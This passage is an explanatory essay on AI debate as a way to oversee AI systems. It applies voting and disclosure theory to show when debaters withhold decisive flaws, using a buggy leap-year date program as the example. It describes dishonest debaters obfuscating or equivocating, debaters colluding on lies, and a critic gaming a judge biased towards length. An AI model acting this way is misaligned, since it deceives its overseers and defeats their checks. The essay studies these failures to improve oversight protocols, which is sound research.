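# Disclosure of decisive flaws in single-round and multi-stage debate

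## What is a decisive flaw, and which debate rules could bring it out?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check. Two systems argue before a judge, usually a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge decides which made the better case. The method is meant to work by rewarding each debater when the other loses, which gives each a reason to point out flaws in the other's case. Whether debaters do so depends partly on the rules of the debate. Long before anyone proposed the method for AI, economists and political scientists were studying how such rules affect what speakers reveal.

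Suppose a property firm wants a program that counts the days between two dates, and an AI system, the proposer, submits one. The program passes the tests that came with the job, but it treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, so it wrongly counts 2100 as one. For 28 February to 1 March 2100, it returns 2 days instead of 1. A second system, the critic, has found the error. The judge, a weaker model that would not have found it alone, must accept or reject the program. The judge will accept it if the critic doesn't disclose the error. If the critic supplies the two dates, the judge can run the program on them, check the answer against a calendar and reject the program.

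In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) set up nearly this situation with 976 competitive-programming problems. One model wrote a solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed with it, and could support a disagreement with an input that broke the program. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one pairing, the debating model could solve about 74% of the problems alone and the judge about 65%.

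The leap-year error is a *decisive flaw*, meaning a defect in an option or argument that would change the judge's decision if someone disclosed it and the judge understood it. A badly named variable in the same program is also a flaw, but it is unlikely to be decisive.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described the original debate game in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and the reward is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's win is the other's loss. They proposed training the debaters by self-play, much as programs learned Go, with the judge's verdicts as the training signal. After training, the system can give its answer without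 holding a debate.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice discloses that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob can answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply exposes something wrong with the previous statement, and the judge's opinion flips each time. If the exchange stops too early, or one debater skips a reply, the judge chooses the wrong destination. Irving and colleagues state that correctness depends on Alice pointing out the flaws in Bob's arguments, which is why they want to keep the contest adversarial. If both debaters earned a bonus whenever both seemed honest, they could collude on a consistent set of lies.

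Later versions depend on disclosure at least as much. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) keeps the debate running after training but without the human. The user trusts debater A's output as long as debater B does not point out a flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which Alice defends her work by breaking it into sub-claims and Bob picks one to dispute. They repeat this until a single small claim is left for a human to rule on, so the human sees a flaw only if Bob steers the debate towards it.

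### What it means to disclose everything that matters

The pair of dates in the programming case is a *verifiable argument*. The critic can withhold it but cannot fake it, because the judge can run the program. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, explain why a theorist might consider only verifiable arguments. If the opponent can point out a false claim, and the judge can test it and penalise whoever made it, making the claim is a losing move. Their simplest model therefore leaves out lying, and debaters choose only what to say and what to withhold.

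Many real arguments are not like this. For example, "This code will be a nightmare to maintain" is hard to check, and a critic rewarded for winning may find other ways to win. In preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026; RLAIF is training a model on another model's feedback), an unconstrained critic quickly came to dominate by writing at great length, because the judge was biased towards long answers.

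What a debater gains by speaking also depends on the judge's *persuasion rule*, the announced mapping from arguments to decisions. For the date program, a sensible rule would be to reject it if the critic shows an input on which it fails, and otherwise to accept it.

The political scientists Hafer and Landa (2015) define disclosure in stricter terms in *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate*, which studies speakers who address a group before it votes by majority rule. They call an argument *potentially consequential* if making it has some chance of changing the outcome. This is the formal counterpart of a decisive flaw, except that nobody needs to know beforehand how the audience will respond to it. A debate achieves *full revelation* when every potentially consequential argument has been made.

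That requires less than the name suggests. Once the judge has seen the program fail and no reply could overcome that failure, the critic doesn't need to mention complaints about variable names. Likewise, the holiday debate never covers the beaches.

To predict what debaters will disclose, theorists look for an *equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one for each participant, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. Both debaters staying silent is an equilibrium if neither would do better by being the only one to speak up. In a two-player zero-sum game, each debater's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, as Kovařík and Carey point out. But voting games with many voters can have several equilibria with different outcomes, and Hafer and Landa concentrate on those that reveal the most. So a theorem that a fully revealing equilibrium exists does not guarantee that debaters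 will end up in it.

### Three design choices

"Single-round" and "sequential" are ambiguous terms in discussions of debate. A single-round debate may be one in which each side speaks once, or one in which all the deciding happens at the end, however long the debate lasts. "Sequential" may describe the speeches or the votes. These terms conflate three choices that a designer can make independently.

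One is the number of *speech rounds*, which are turns, or exchanges of turns, in which nobody decides anything. In the programming case, if there is only one turn, the critic shows that the program fails in 2100 and the judge rules. A second turn lets the proposer reply that nobody needs dates that far ahead. A third lets the critic quote the firm's specification, which mentions 99-year leases. If the debate stops after the second turn, the judge knows about the error but wrongly dismisses it.

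Debate rules also set the order of speech. In *sequential speech* the debaters take turns, each hearing the last statement before making the next. In *simultaneous speech* both commit to their arguments without seeing the other's. A critic that speaks after the proposer's defence can respond to it directly ("you say that no date goes past 2099, but look at page 4"), while one that speaks at the same time has to guess what the defence will be. Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous moves as a remedy if going first or second turned out to be an advantage, but warned that the resulting game might be noisier or harder to learn.

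Debaters can speak simultaneously or in turn, whatever the number of rounds. Elasky and colleagues ran two rounds with simultaneous speeches in each, though the critic saw the program before it took a position. Kovařík and Carey have the debaters choose their answers simultaneously and then argue in turn. In *Writeup*, an account of debates between people at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe rules under which both sides submit arguments at the same time, then objections at the same time, and the next round narrows to a single disputed objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that debaters can take turns even under a simultaneous format, by alternating in sending empty messages.

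The remaining choice is how many *judging stages* there are, and which of them have a debate beforehand. A judging stage is a point at which the judge or the voters decide something. Accepting or rejecting one program takes only one such decision, so the case needs more candidates. Say the firm has three:

- Fast, the program with the leap-year error
- Thorough, which gets every date right but runs slowly
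- Cautious, which runs at a tolerable speed and refuses any date after 2099

A panel votes first between Fast and Thorough, then between the winner and Cautious. This order is the *agenda*. Under *single-debate voting*, all debate takes place before the first vote. Under *open-debate voting*, the debaters may reopen the debate before every vote, so they can argue again about the remaining two options after the panel eliminates Fast or Thorough.

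Single-debate voting doesn't limit the number of speeches, so its one debate could run to forty rounds. Unlike multi-stage debate, it doesn't let anyone speak *after* an option has been eliminated. Hafer and Landa prove that allowing these later speeches can lead to full revelation *without delay*, meaning in the first debate, before any vote.

| Format | Speech rounds | Order of speech | When the judge or voters decide |
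|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Up to a set limit | In turn | Once, at the end |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | A set number | At once, or in turn by way of empty messages | Once, at the end |
| Barnes and colleagues | Up to a depth limit | At once | Once, at the end |
| Elasky and colleagues | Two | At once | Once, at the end |
| Single-debate voting | Any number | Either | At several votes, with debate only before the first |
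| Open-debate voting | Any number | Either | At several votes, with debate allowed before each |

The AI formats in the table vary in their rounds and order of speech, but each has a single judging stage. This is true even of the OpenAI rules, where each round discards most of the argument, because the judge does not choose what to discard and decides nothing until the last round is over.

### Undiscovered, misunderstood, withheld

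The judge could come to accept the faulty date program in three different ways, and a rule that prevents one may do nothing to prevent the others.

A decisive flaw may go undisclosed because nobody found it. Irving and colleagues assume debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger debater might lie in ways that the other cannot refute. They also worry that two debaters who have both learned to be honest could forget how to spot lies for lack of practice. Barnes and colleagues found an intermediate case, in which a dishonest debater could make a very large argument with a slight flaw somewhere inside it. The honest debater might know that the argument had to be wrong but be unable to say where, and the rules treated an argument as correct if nobody could point out a flaw in it. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Li and colleagues describe it as a major obstacle for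 earlier protocols, and much of the later complexity theory of debate tries to get around it.

The critic may also have disclosed the error without the judge grasping it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 of a proof, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. Researchers at OpenAI ran into trouble with a much simpler question, about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside. The dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice plus the air, depending on which step the honest debater was attacking, and the honest debater could not reliably make the judge see the switch.

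AI judges can also fail simply by not checking for themselves. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts from a pairing in which the judge, gpt-oss-20B, got no benefit from debate. The judge had done its own verification for 67–82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but for only 16–31% when there was one. It was summarising the critic's disagreement as testimony. The critic in this pairing was also no better than the judge at telling right programs from wrong, so the lack of checking was not the only problem. Debate does not help every AI judge. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and fell from 85.26% to 78.95% with Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was not significant at the 5% level.

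The last possibility is that the critic found the error and withheld it. To an observer, this looks the same as not finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried to measure the gap between a model's ability to recognise a poor answer and its ability to explain what is wrong. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied the same question for code. They trained a model to tell good answers from bad, as a measure of what the critic could recognise, but found many cases where the critic caught a problem that this model missed. They tentatively concluded that the measure was not good enough and left the question to future work.

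A debater might withhold a winning argument when there are three programs to choose from, though not when there is only one and the critic wins if the judge rejects it. Suppose one debater favours Fast, the other favours Thorough, and both would accept Cautious, which the panel will choose if it hears nothing new. Neither debater knows how much the panel will care about dates after 2100. If either brings up the leases, the panel may switch to Thorough, or it may decide that speed matters more and switch to Fast. If both debaters dislike gambles, both will say nothing. They care about which program wins, as Hafer and Landa's speakers care about which policy wins, and not about beating each other. *Rules of Debate* (Dickson, Hafer and Landa, 2008) adds a related motive for silence. Speaking can backfire when an audience learns a good deal even from arguments that fail to convince it, and in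 the paper's model this discourages speakers under every debate rule considered.

The formal results on voting concern withheld flaws. Hafer and Landa assume in their model that the speakers have every argument at hand and that each listener who hears one works out correctly whether it persuades her. This rules out undiscovered and misunderstood arguments, so the only open question is whether the speakers choose to talk.

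## Does one debate before the decision make debaters disclose everything that matters?

Under Hafer and Landa's assumptions, two opponents leave nothing out when the panel has two options, because whatever hurts one side helps the other. With three or more options, they may withhold information however long the debate lasts, because both may prefer the decision the panel would make without it to the risk of disclosing it.

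### When rivalry is enough

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competing parties will bring out all the relevant information if it is verifiable. They found that competition is sometimes unnecessary for this and sometimes not enough.

Suppose the judge in the date program example hears only from the proposer, who has run the program for every century year. The proposer shows the judge correct results for 2000 and 2400, but nothing for 2100. A shrewd judge will suspect that the program gets 2100 wrong, because the proposer would have shown a good result. So the judge learns of the problem without a critic. But this works only if the judge knows that the missing test exists, knows what the proposer wants, and thinks to draw a conclusion from the omission. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't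 generally make up for a judge being naive or poorly informed.

Competition can lead the parties to disclose everything when their interests are sufficiently opposed. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarize Milgrom and Roberts' condition as requiring that, whatever the facts are, at least one party wants them known. Full revelation is then the only equilibrium. If the program fails in 2100, the critic wants the judge to know, and if it works, the proposer does. One of them will always show the test, so the judge can simply believe what it sees.

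The judge also doesn't need to check much. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied parties who speak in turn and can prove only some of what they claim. They found that surprisingly little proof is enough if the decision maker knows that the speakers want different decisions, because one of them will always have a reason to correct a mistaken conclusion. The persuasion rule for the date program relies on this. Nobody could prove that the program always works by running it on every pair of dates, but the critic can prove that it fails on one pair.

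Rivalry alone does not guarantee any of this, as Gentzkow and Kamenica show with an example of two drug companies. Each company can let customers find out whether its drug works for them, or it can disclose nothing. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if they think a drug is more likely than not to work for them. If neither company discloses, each sells to 25% of the market. If both disclose, each sells to 34%, because some of the choosier customers now buy. But a company that discloses alone sells to only 20% while its rival sells to 40%, because most customers learn that the first drug won't work for them, and those who always buy then choose the other. So neither company discloses, although both would if they colluded.

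The problem arises because each company can disclose only facts about its own drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that full revelation would be an equilibrium if each could also disclose facts about the other's drug. Debaters can normally disclose facts about their opponent's side as well as their own.

These results also assume that the party that wants the facts known knows what they are and how the judge will react to them. The critic knows that the program fails in 2100 and that a judge who sees the failure will reject the program. But a debater who doesn't know whether an argument will help or hurt her case can't be sure she wants the judge to hear it.

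### Arguments that may backfire

Hafer and Landa build their model around this uncertainty. An argument that persuades some people will fail to persuade others, who may then turn against the side that made it. Suppose someone hears that preserving human life outranks every other right, and finds on reflection that she doesn't believe it. She has learned something about her own position on abortion, and the speaker might have done better to say nothing. Hafer and Landa note that in the earlier models of verifiable argument, the same arguments convince every type of listener.

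In their model the options lie on a line from 0 to 1, which in politics runs from left to right. Everybody knows that the left debater wants the outcome as close to 0 as possible and the right debater wants it as close to 1 as possible. The debaters' utility is *strictly concave*, meaning that each further step away from a debater's ideal lowers their utility by more than the step before. A debater would therefore rather have 1/2 for certain than toss a coin between 1/3 and 2/3.

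The firm's three date programs fit on this line if 0 means that only speed matters and 1 means that only handling every date matters. Fast is at 1/3, Cautious at 1/2 and Thorough at 2/3. The left debater favours Fast and the right debater favours Thorough.

The voters also have ideal points on the line, but they don't know where and find out by listening. For a voter whose true ideal point is θ, each new argument is like the toss of a biased coin, moving her to the right with probability θ and to the left otherwise. It makes no difference which debater raises it, Hafer and Landa reason, because anyone can turn a right-wing argument into a left-wing one by adding "isn't that silly" at the end. They also assume that a voter learns as much from an argument she rejects as from one she accepts.

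Before hearing anything, a voter considers every value of θ equally likely. If she has heard r arguments that moved her to the right and l that moved her to the left, Bayes' rule puts her expected ideal point at

(r + 1) / (r + l + 2)

The voter's expected ideal point starts at 1/2. One argument moves it to 2/3 or 1/3. Two arguments in the same direction move it to 3/4 or 1/4, and two in opposite directions leave it at 1/2. In the examples below, voters have *quadratic loss*: a voter's loss from an option is the square of its distance from her ideal point. She therefore prefers the option nearest to her expected ideal point.

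The debaters know what each voter has heard so far and how she responded, but neither they nor the voter knows how she will respond to the next argument. The voters' ideal points are independent of one another, so the same argument may move one voter right and another left.

A debate rule consists of a speaking order and a closing rule. Debaters may speak in turn or at the same time, as long as each gets at least one chance, and may make any number of arguments per turn. The debate ends after a set number of turns if the closing rule is *fixed*, or when nobody wants to add anything if it is *open-ended*.

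### With two options, the losing side has nothing to lose

Suppose the firm has dropped Cautious, and the panel must choose between Fast at 1/3 and Thorough at 2/3. The debaters' only remaining argument is about the 99-year leases. It will move some voters towards Thorough, while others will think about how rarely anyone looks up the end of a lease and move towards Fast. Every voter's expected ideal point is 1/2, halfway between the two programs. Say that undecided voters choose Fast.

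The right debater is certain to lose if nobody mentions the leases, but he has an even chance of winning a majority if he mentions them. He may instead convince the panel that it wants Fast, but that leaves him no worse off, because Fast was going to win anyway. The left debater would prefer that he not mention the leases, but she can't stop him.

Hafer and Landa prove that with two options, equilibrium debate is fully revealing under every speaking order and every closing rule (Theorem 3.1). In their proof, the trailing debater gains by making the remaining arguments whenever a favorable response from enough voters could overturn the other's lead. An open-ended debate therefore stops only when the trailing side can no longer catch up or no arguments are left, so no argument that could change the outcome goes unmade.

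A fixed closing rule makes the proof harder, because the debater with the last turn may be ahead and content to stop. Suppose the left debater has the last turn. If the right debater leaves any arguments unmade, the left debater can try them when she is behind and keep quiet when she is ahead. He therefore does best to make all the remaining arguments on his own last turn, leaving her none to choose from. If both speak at once in the final turn, one of them would do better by adding more whenever they stop short of full revelation.

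The theorem depends on there being only two options, so that whatever improves one debater's chances worsens the other's by the same amount. Either debater can also make every argument alone, and so can always secure the chances that full disclosure would give. Neither can do better than that without lowering the other's chances, which the other can prevent by making the missing arguments.

### With three options, both sides may prefer silence

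If Cautious is back at 1/2, it wins when nobody mentions the leases, because every voter still has an expected ideal point of 1/2. If somebody mentions them, a majority of the panel will move to 2/3 and choose Thorough, or to 1/3 and choose Fast, with equal probability.

Let the debaters have quadratic loss too. The left debater's ideal point is 0, so her expected utility is

- with silence, −(1/2)² = −0.25
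- with disclosure, ½ × −(1/3)² + ½ × −(2/3)² = −5/18, or about −0.278

The right debater's figures are the same by symmetry. So neither debater mentions the leases, and the panel chooses Cautious without hearing the one argument that would have changed its decision.

No debate rule can fix this, because there is only one argument to make and neither debater wants to make it, regardless of speaking order or number of turns. There is a technical exception when the debaters speak simultaneously. If each expects the other to bring up the leases, the panel will learn about them anyway, so each may as well speak. Hafer and Landa exclude this equilibrium by ruling out *dominated* strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Speaking is dominated here because it is never better than silence for either debater, and it is worse if the other would have stayed silent.

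Their political example has the same structure. A legislature must choose between rates of 18%, 25% and 38% for a tax on certain investment profits. Libby wants a much higher rate than any now in force, and Rich wants the lowest rate possible. If nobody says anything new, 25% will win. The only argument not yet made is that a higher rate would hurt private equity firms, which are hostile to unions. Members who side with the unions will see this as a reason to raise the tax, and the others will see it as a reason not to. Neither Libby nor Rich knows which group is in the majority. If all debate must happen before the first vote, both would rather accept 25% than raise the argument.

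Hafer and Landa prove in Theorem 3.2 that, with more than two options and single-debate voting, no debate rule guarantees full revelation without delay for every set of options and every agenda. The example with options at 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 is enough to prove this because it is a counterexample to every debate rule.

The theorem still allows a single debate to bring everything out when there are three options. With the same three programs, suppose every voter has already heard one argument that moved her to the left, so that her expected ideal point is 1/3 and Fast is winning. If the one remaining argument moves a majority to the right, they return to 1/2 and choose Cautious. If it moves them further left, they go to 1/4, and Fast is still the nearest option. The right debater can only gain by speaking, so he speaks. A single debate fails when the panel is about to choose a compromise that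 both debaters would rather keep.

### Which assumption produces the silence?

The two debaters rank the three programs in opposite orders, but both prefer Cautious to a coin toss between the other two. Their rankings seem to meet Milgrom and Roberts' condition that the parties' interests be opposed, but opposite rankings of options don't imply opposite rankings of gambles over those options. If the debaters' reward were zero-sum, any gamble that hurt one would help the other, so they could not both prefer silence.

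The debaters' ignorance matters just as much. If they knew how the panel would react to the leases, the right debater would bring them up whenever the panel was going to move right, and the left debater would whenever it was going to move left, so the argument would always come out. But neither debater knows whether raising the leases would help their side. Because the debaters know no more than the voters do about how the argument would be received, even a shrewd voter can't infer anything from their silence.

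The result also requires that debaters dislike risk. If their loss were proportional to distance rather than to its square, each would lose 1/2 on average with or without disclosure, and so would be indifferent between the two. Debaters who liked risk would choose to disclose.

The debaters would face the same gamble before a single judge choosing among the three programs, and they would keep quiet then too. But the number of voters does affect whether their silence leaves the panel worse off. For a single judge, hearing about the leases lowers the expected squared distance between the chosen program and her true ideal point from 1/12 to 1/18. For three voters with independent ideal points, the average improvement is zero, because the majority gets a program that suits it better but any voter in the minority gets one that suits her worse than Cautious would have. Hafer and Landa's theorems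 are about whether debaters disclose their arguments, and disclosure does not always benefit the voters.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's main theorem also shows why competition doesn't help here. They call a setting *Blackwell-connected* if each sender, whatever the others do, can alone produce any more informative outcome that the group could produce. The drug companies' market is not Blackwell-connected, because neither company can disclose anything about the other's drug. In a Blackwell-connected setting where the senders move simultaneously, competition never leaves the audience with less information than collusion would. The debate about the leases is Blackwell-connected, because either debater can make the argument alone. But if the debaters colluded they would choose silence, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the panel will hear the argument.

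A voter may also learn less from an argument she rejects than from one she accepts. Hafer and Landa cite laboratory evidence that people may not revise their views after hearing an argument that fails to convince them. If unpersuaded voters stayed at 1/2, the right debater could mention the leases without risk, because the panel would either move his way or not move. Hafer and Landa reply that his opponent would then put the same point the other way round and win over the voters he had left unmoved. This restores the risk only if the opponent still has a turn.

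### Why a chance to reply can mean less disclosure

The debate rule didn't matter when only one argument was left to make. When two are left, the debaters may stop after the first, and the rule for closing debate affects whether they start at all. Hafer and Landa show this in an example with four options, but its arithmetic is wrong as written.

Hafer and Landa's paper is a draft dated 10 June 2015, and no later or published version seems to have appeared. It is unfinished in places, with a placeholder where the number of a lemma should be. The options in the example are 1/4, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the reasoning wrongly treats 1/3 as closer to 1/2 (1/6 away) than to 1/4 (1/12 away). With the options as printed, neither debater speaks under either closing rule. The proof of Theorem 3.2 repeats the error, which is one reason to rely on the simpler example with three options. But if the leftmost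 option moves from 1/4 to 1/8 and the debaters' utilities stay the same, the example works as intended.

Three voters all start at 1/2, and they have not yet heard either of two arguments. If nobody speaks, 1/2 wins. If the voters hear one argument and a majority moves right, that majority's expected ideal point is 2/3, and the option at 2/3 wins. If a majority moves left, its expected ideal point is 1/3, but 1/2 still wins because it is the nearest option. A single argument can therefore only help the right debater.

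Two arguments are riskier. Voters whom both arguments have moved left have an expected ideal point of 1/4, and the nearest option is now 1/8. Each voter is equally likely to take both arguments to the right, both to the left, or one each way. The chance that at least two of the three voters take both to the left is therefore 7/27, and the chance that at least two take both to the right is the same. (The draft has 10/64, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)

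Hafer and Landa give the left debater utilities of 1, 8/9, 2/3 and 0 for the four options from left to right. Suitable values for the right debater are 0, 8/9, 0.97 and 1. The table shows what each debater can expect if the debate stops after no arguments, one argument or both.

| Arguments heard | What the panel chooses | Left debater | Right debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 for certain | 0.89 | 0.89 |
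| One | 1/2 or 2/3, equally likely | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Both | 1/8 with probability 7/27, 1/2 with 13/27, 3/4 with 7/27 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Both debaters prefer silence to full disclosure. The right debater would most like the panel to hear exactly one argument.

Under a fixed closing rule, the left debater takes one turn, the right debater takes one turn, and the debate closes. If the left debater says nothing, the right debater makes one argument and stops, which leaves her with 0.78. She can foresee this but can't do better by speaking. If she made both arguments herself, she would get only 0.69. If she made one, the panel would learn at least as much as he was about to tell it, and he could then add the other if that suited him. So she stays silent, he makes one argument, and the panel never hears the other, although it might still have changed the result. Hafer and Landa call this partial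 revelation.

Suppose instead that the debate continues for as long as anyone wants to speak. If the right debater makes his one argument and a majority moves left, the panel would still choose 1/2, so under the fixed rule he would have lost nothing. But the left debater can now reply, and she gains by doing so because the two or more voters already leaning left are more likely than not to take the second argument in the same direction. If exactly two are leaning left, she has a 4/9 chance of getting 1/8 and otherwise keeps 1/2. Replying gives her an expected value of about 0.94, compared with 0.89 if she stops. The same reply lowers the right debater's expected value from 0.89 to about 0.43.

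He has to account for this before he speaks. His argument has an even chance of prompting her reply, so speaking is worth about 0.70 to him. Silence is worth 0.89, so he says nothing. She is in a similar position, because speaking first would be worth only about 0.75 to her, so neither debater makes any argument.

The open-ended rule gives both debaters more opportunity to speak than the fixed rule does, but the panel hears less. Gentzkow and Kamenica make the general point that when senders can always add more, each may hold back information he would like to reveal, because revealing it would provoke others into revealing something worse for him. A right of reply can therefore reduce disclosure, at least when the debaters care about which option wins and there is a compromise to protect.

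The order of the votes, by contrast, makes no difference under single-debate voting. Voters learn nothing new after the debate, so their preferences stay the same from one vote to the next. In this model, the option that the median voter prefers then beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. This option, called the *Condorcet winner*, wins the final vote wherever it appears on the agenda. If nobody has mentioned the leases, Cautious wins whether the panel votes on it first or last. The debaters know this when they decide what to say, so rearranging the agenda can't give them a reason to speak. The agenda could affect what they disclose only if they could speak again after the panel had eliminated an option.

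## Why does allowing a debate before every vote bring arguments out at the start?

Under single-debate voting, the debaters can keep quiet about the leases because they never get another chance to speak. If they can speak again after the first vote, one debater has nothing left to lose by raising the leases once the panel has eliminated Fast or Thorough. The other can foresee this and does better to raise them first.

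### The three programs again

As before, Fast is at 1/3, Cautious at 1/2 and Thorough at 2/3. Every panel member's expected ideal point is 1/2, and the only argument left to make is about the leases. The panel votes first between Fast and Thorough, then between the winner and Cautious, and the debaters may speak before each vote.

Suppose nobody mentions the leases in the first debate, so the panel is indifferent between Fast and Thorough. Suppose everyone expects it to advance Thorough in that case. The second vote is then between Thorough and Cautious, and Cautious will win unless somebody speaks. The right debater therefore has every reason to raise the leases in the second debate. If a majority moves right, the panel chooses Thorough. If a majority moves left, the panel would prefer Fast, but Fast has already been eliminated, so it chooses Cautious, as it would have done anyway.

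The left debater therefore knows from the start that the panel will hear about the leases. She can only affect whether Fast is still available when the panel hears about them.

| When the panel hears about the leases | If a majority moves right | If a majority moves left | Left debater | Right debater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Cautious | Cautious | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| Before the first vote | Thorough | Fast | −0.278 | −0.278 |
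| Before the second vote, with Fast gone | Thorough | Cautious | −0.347 | −0.181 |

Both debaters would accept permanent silence about the leases, but the right debater would raise them in the second debate if they hadn't come up by then. The left debater therefore expects −0.278 if she raises them before the first vote and −0.347 if she waits, so she raises them early. The right debater would rather she waited, but he can't stop her. If everyone expected the panel to send Fast through instead, their roles would be reversed and he would speak early.

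Hafer and Landa's tax example works the same way, without the tie. The legislature votes first between 18% and 38%, then between the winner and 25%. A majority currently prefers 38% to 18%, so 38% will win the first vote if nobody speaks. Libby, who wants a high rate, would then bring up the private equity firms before the second vote, because the worst outcome she could get is 25%. Rich, who wants a low rate, therefore brings them up before the first vote, when members can still choose 18% if most of them turn out to be hostile to unions.

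### What the theorem guarantees

Hafer and Landa generalize this in Theorem 3.3. With more than two options, open-debate voting has an equilibrium with full revelation in the first debate for every debate rule, set of options and agenda. If the schedule leaves out the debate before even one vote, no such equilibrium exists for some set of options and some agenda.

A schedule with fewer debates still works in some cases. But a designer who doesn't know in advance what the options will be, or what the panel will think of them, can rely only on open-debate voting.

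In the theorem's equilibrium, the debaters make every argument that could matter in the first debate, so they don't need to meet again, as long as either of them could insist on it. But a chair who noticed that nobody ever used the second debate might cancel it to save time. The left debater would then have no reason to raise the leases in the first debate, and the panel would go back to choosing Cautious without hearing about them.

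### Working back from the last vote

Hafer and Landa prove that open-debate voting is sufficient by working backwards. Only two options remain at the last vote, so by Theorem 3.1 the debaters will disclose anything that could still change the outcome. If nobody says anything new before the second-to-last vote, the panel will eliminate one of the two options it is voting on, and the debaters will disclose everything in the next debate. The key step, Lemma 5.1, is that at least one debater would rather disclose everything now.

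If the option about to lose is the rightmost one still available, its loss hurts the right debater. The panel will learn the same things either way, but if it learns them after that option is gone, it may have to settle for something further left. By the same reasoning, the left debater wants to save the leftmost option.

An option in the middle takes more work. Call it *a*, and call its nearest neighbours *x* on the left and *y* on the right. Some fully informed panels would have chosen *a*. Without it, some of those will choose *x* and others *y*. Let *p* be the amount by which eliminating *a* raises the probability of *x*, and *q* the amount by which it raises the probability of *y*. The average position of the replacement is

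(*p* × *x* + *q* × *y*) / (*p* + *q*)

If this average is to the left of *a*, the right debater loses from the elimination, because the replacement is further from him on average and is also a gamble. If it is to the right of *a*, the left debater loses. If it is exactly at *a*, both lose, because each gives up a certain result for a gamble with the same average, and both dislike risk. (If *p* and *q* are both zero, no fully informed panel would have chosen *a*, and neither debater minds when the arguments come out.)

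So someone always has a reason to speak before the panel eliminates an option, or at least no reason to wait. Once full revelation is expected in the second-to-last debate, the same reasoning applies to the debate before it, and so on back to the first.

The debaters must also be able to act on these incentives, and in an open-ended debate they can. Whenever the debate pauses, the lemma applies again to any arguments not yet made, and the debater who wants them made can continue.

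With a fixed number of turns, the debater who wants more disclosure may have no turn left. Hafer and Landa argue that if both debaters prefer full disclosure to silence, one of them can secure it by making every argument in a single turn. If only one does, they argue that the debaters' interests are opposed, so the reasoning for two options applies. Their only support for this is a brief assertion that debaters who disagree about full disclosure must also disagree about every smaller amount. This step needs a fuller proof, because risk-averse debaters can agree about some gambles even when they rank the options in opposite orders. The theorem is therefore more secure for open-ended debates than for those with a fixed number of turns.

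### Why no debate can be left out

With three options, there are only two votes. If the only debate comes before the second vote, nobody can disclose anything before the first. If it comes before the first vote, the procedure is single-debate voting, and the panel never hears about the leases.

Suppose the firm receives a fourth program, almost a copy of Cautious, at 0.52. With four options there are three votes, and a designer might want to skip one of the later debates to save time.

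In the first case, the schedule skips the debate before the last vote. The panel votes between Cautious and the near-copy, then between the winner and Fast, then between the winner of that vote and Thorough. If nobody speaks, Cautious wins every vote. In the second debate, Fast and Thorough are both still available and no later debate will follow. The debaters therefore face the same gamble as under single-debate voting, and they stay silent. They have no reason to speak in the first debate either, so the panel never hears about the leases.

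In another example, the schedule skips the debate before the second vote instead. A panel of five first votes between Fast and Thorough, the winner meets Cautious, and the winner of that vote meets the near-copy. If nobody speaks in the first debate, the panel eliminates Fast or Thorough in the first vote and the other in the second, before anyone can speak again. The right debater will raise the leases in the third debate, but by then the leases can only affect the choice between 0.50 and 0.52. Both debaters wait, because waiting is worth about −0.260 to the left debater and −0.240 to the right debater, while disclosing at the start would give each of them −0.278.

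In both cases the panel eliminates Fast and Thorough in consecutive votes with no debate in between. Hafer and Landa use the same construction for longer agendas. They place one extreme option before the missing debate and the other after it, and keep the remaining options close to the centre. Neither debater then gets a chance to speak when only one of the extremes is still available.

The paper's example with the middle debate missing is wrong as written. It has five arguments, and it treats a voter as ten times more likely to take three to the left and two to the right than to take all five to the left. Those are the odds for tosses of a fair coin. The paper assumes that every ideal point is equally likely, which makes every split equally likely too, from all five to the left to all five to the right. With these odds, the undecided voter would keep an extreme option under consideration,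 and the right debater would gain by disclosing everything in the first debate. The example with the near-copy of Cautious avoids this problem because it has only one argument.

### When the agenda decides what voters hear

The agenda doesn't matter under single-debate voting, and under open-debate voting full revelation is possible whatever the agenda. Hafer and Landa show that under rules between these extremes, the order of the votes can determine whether the debaters speak at all.

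Their Example 2 has options at 1/7, 1/2, 4/7 and 6/7, three arguments and three voters. Two of the voters have already heard all three arguments. One moved left after each argument, and the other moved right. The third voter has heard none and has the deciding vote. The left debater speaks first, the right debater replies, and the debate closes. There is a debate before each of the first two votes but none before the last.

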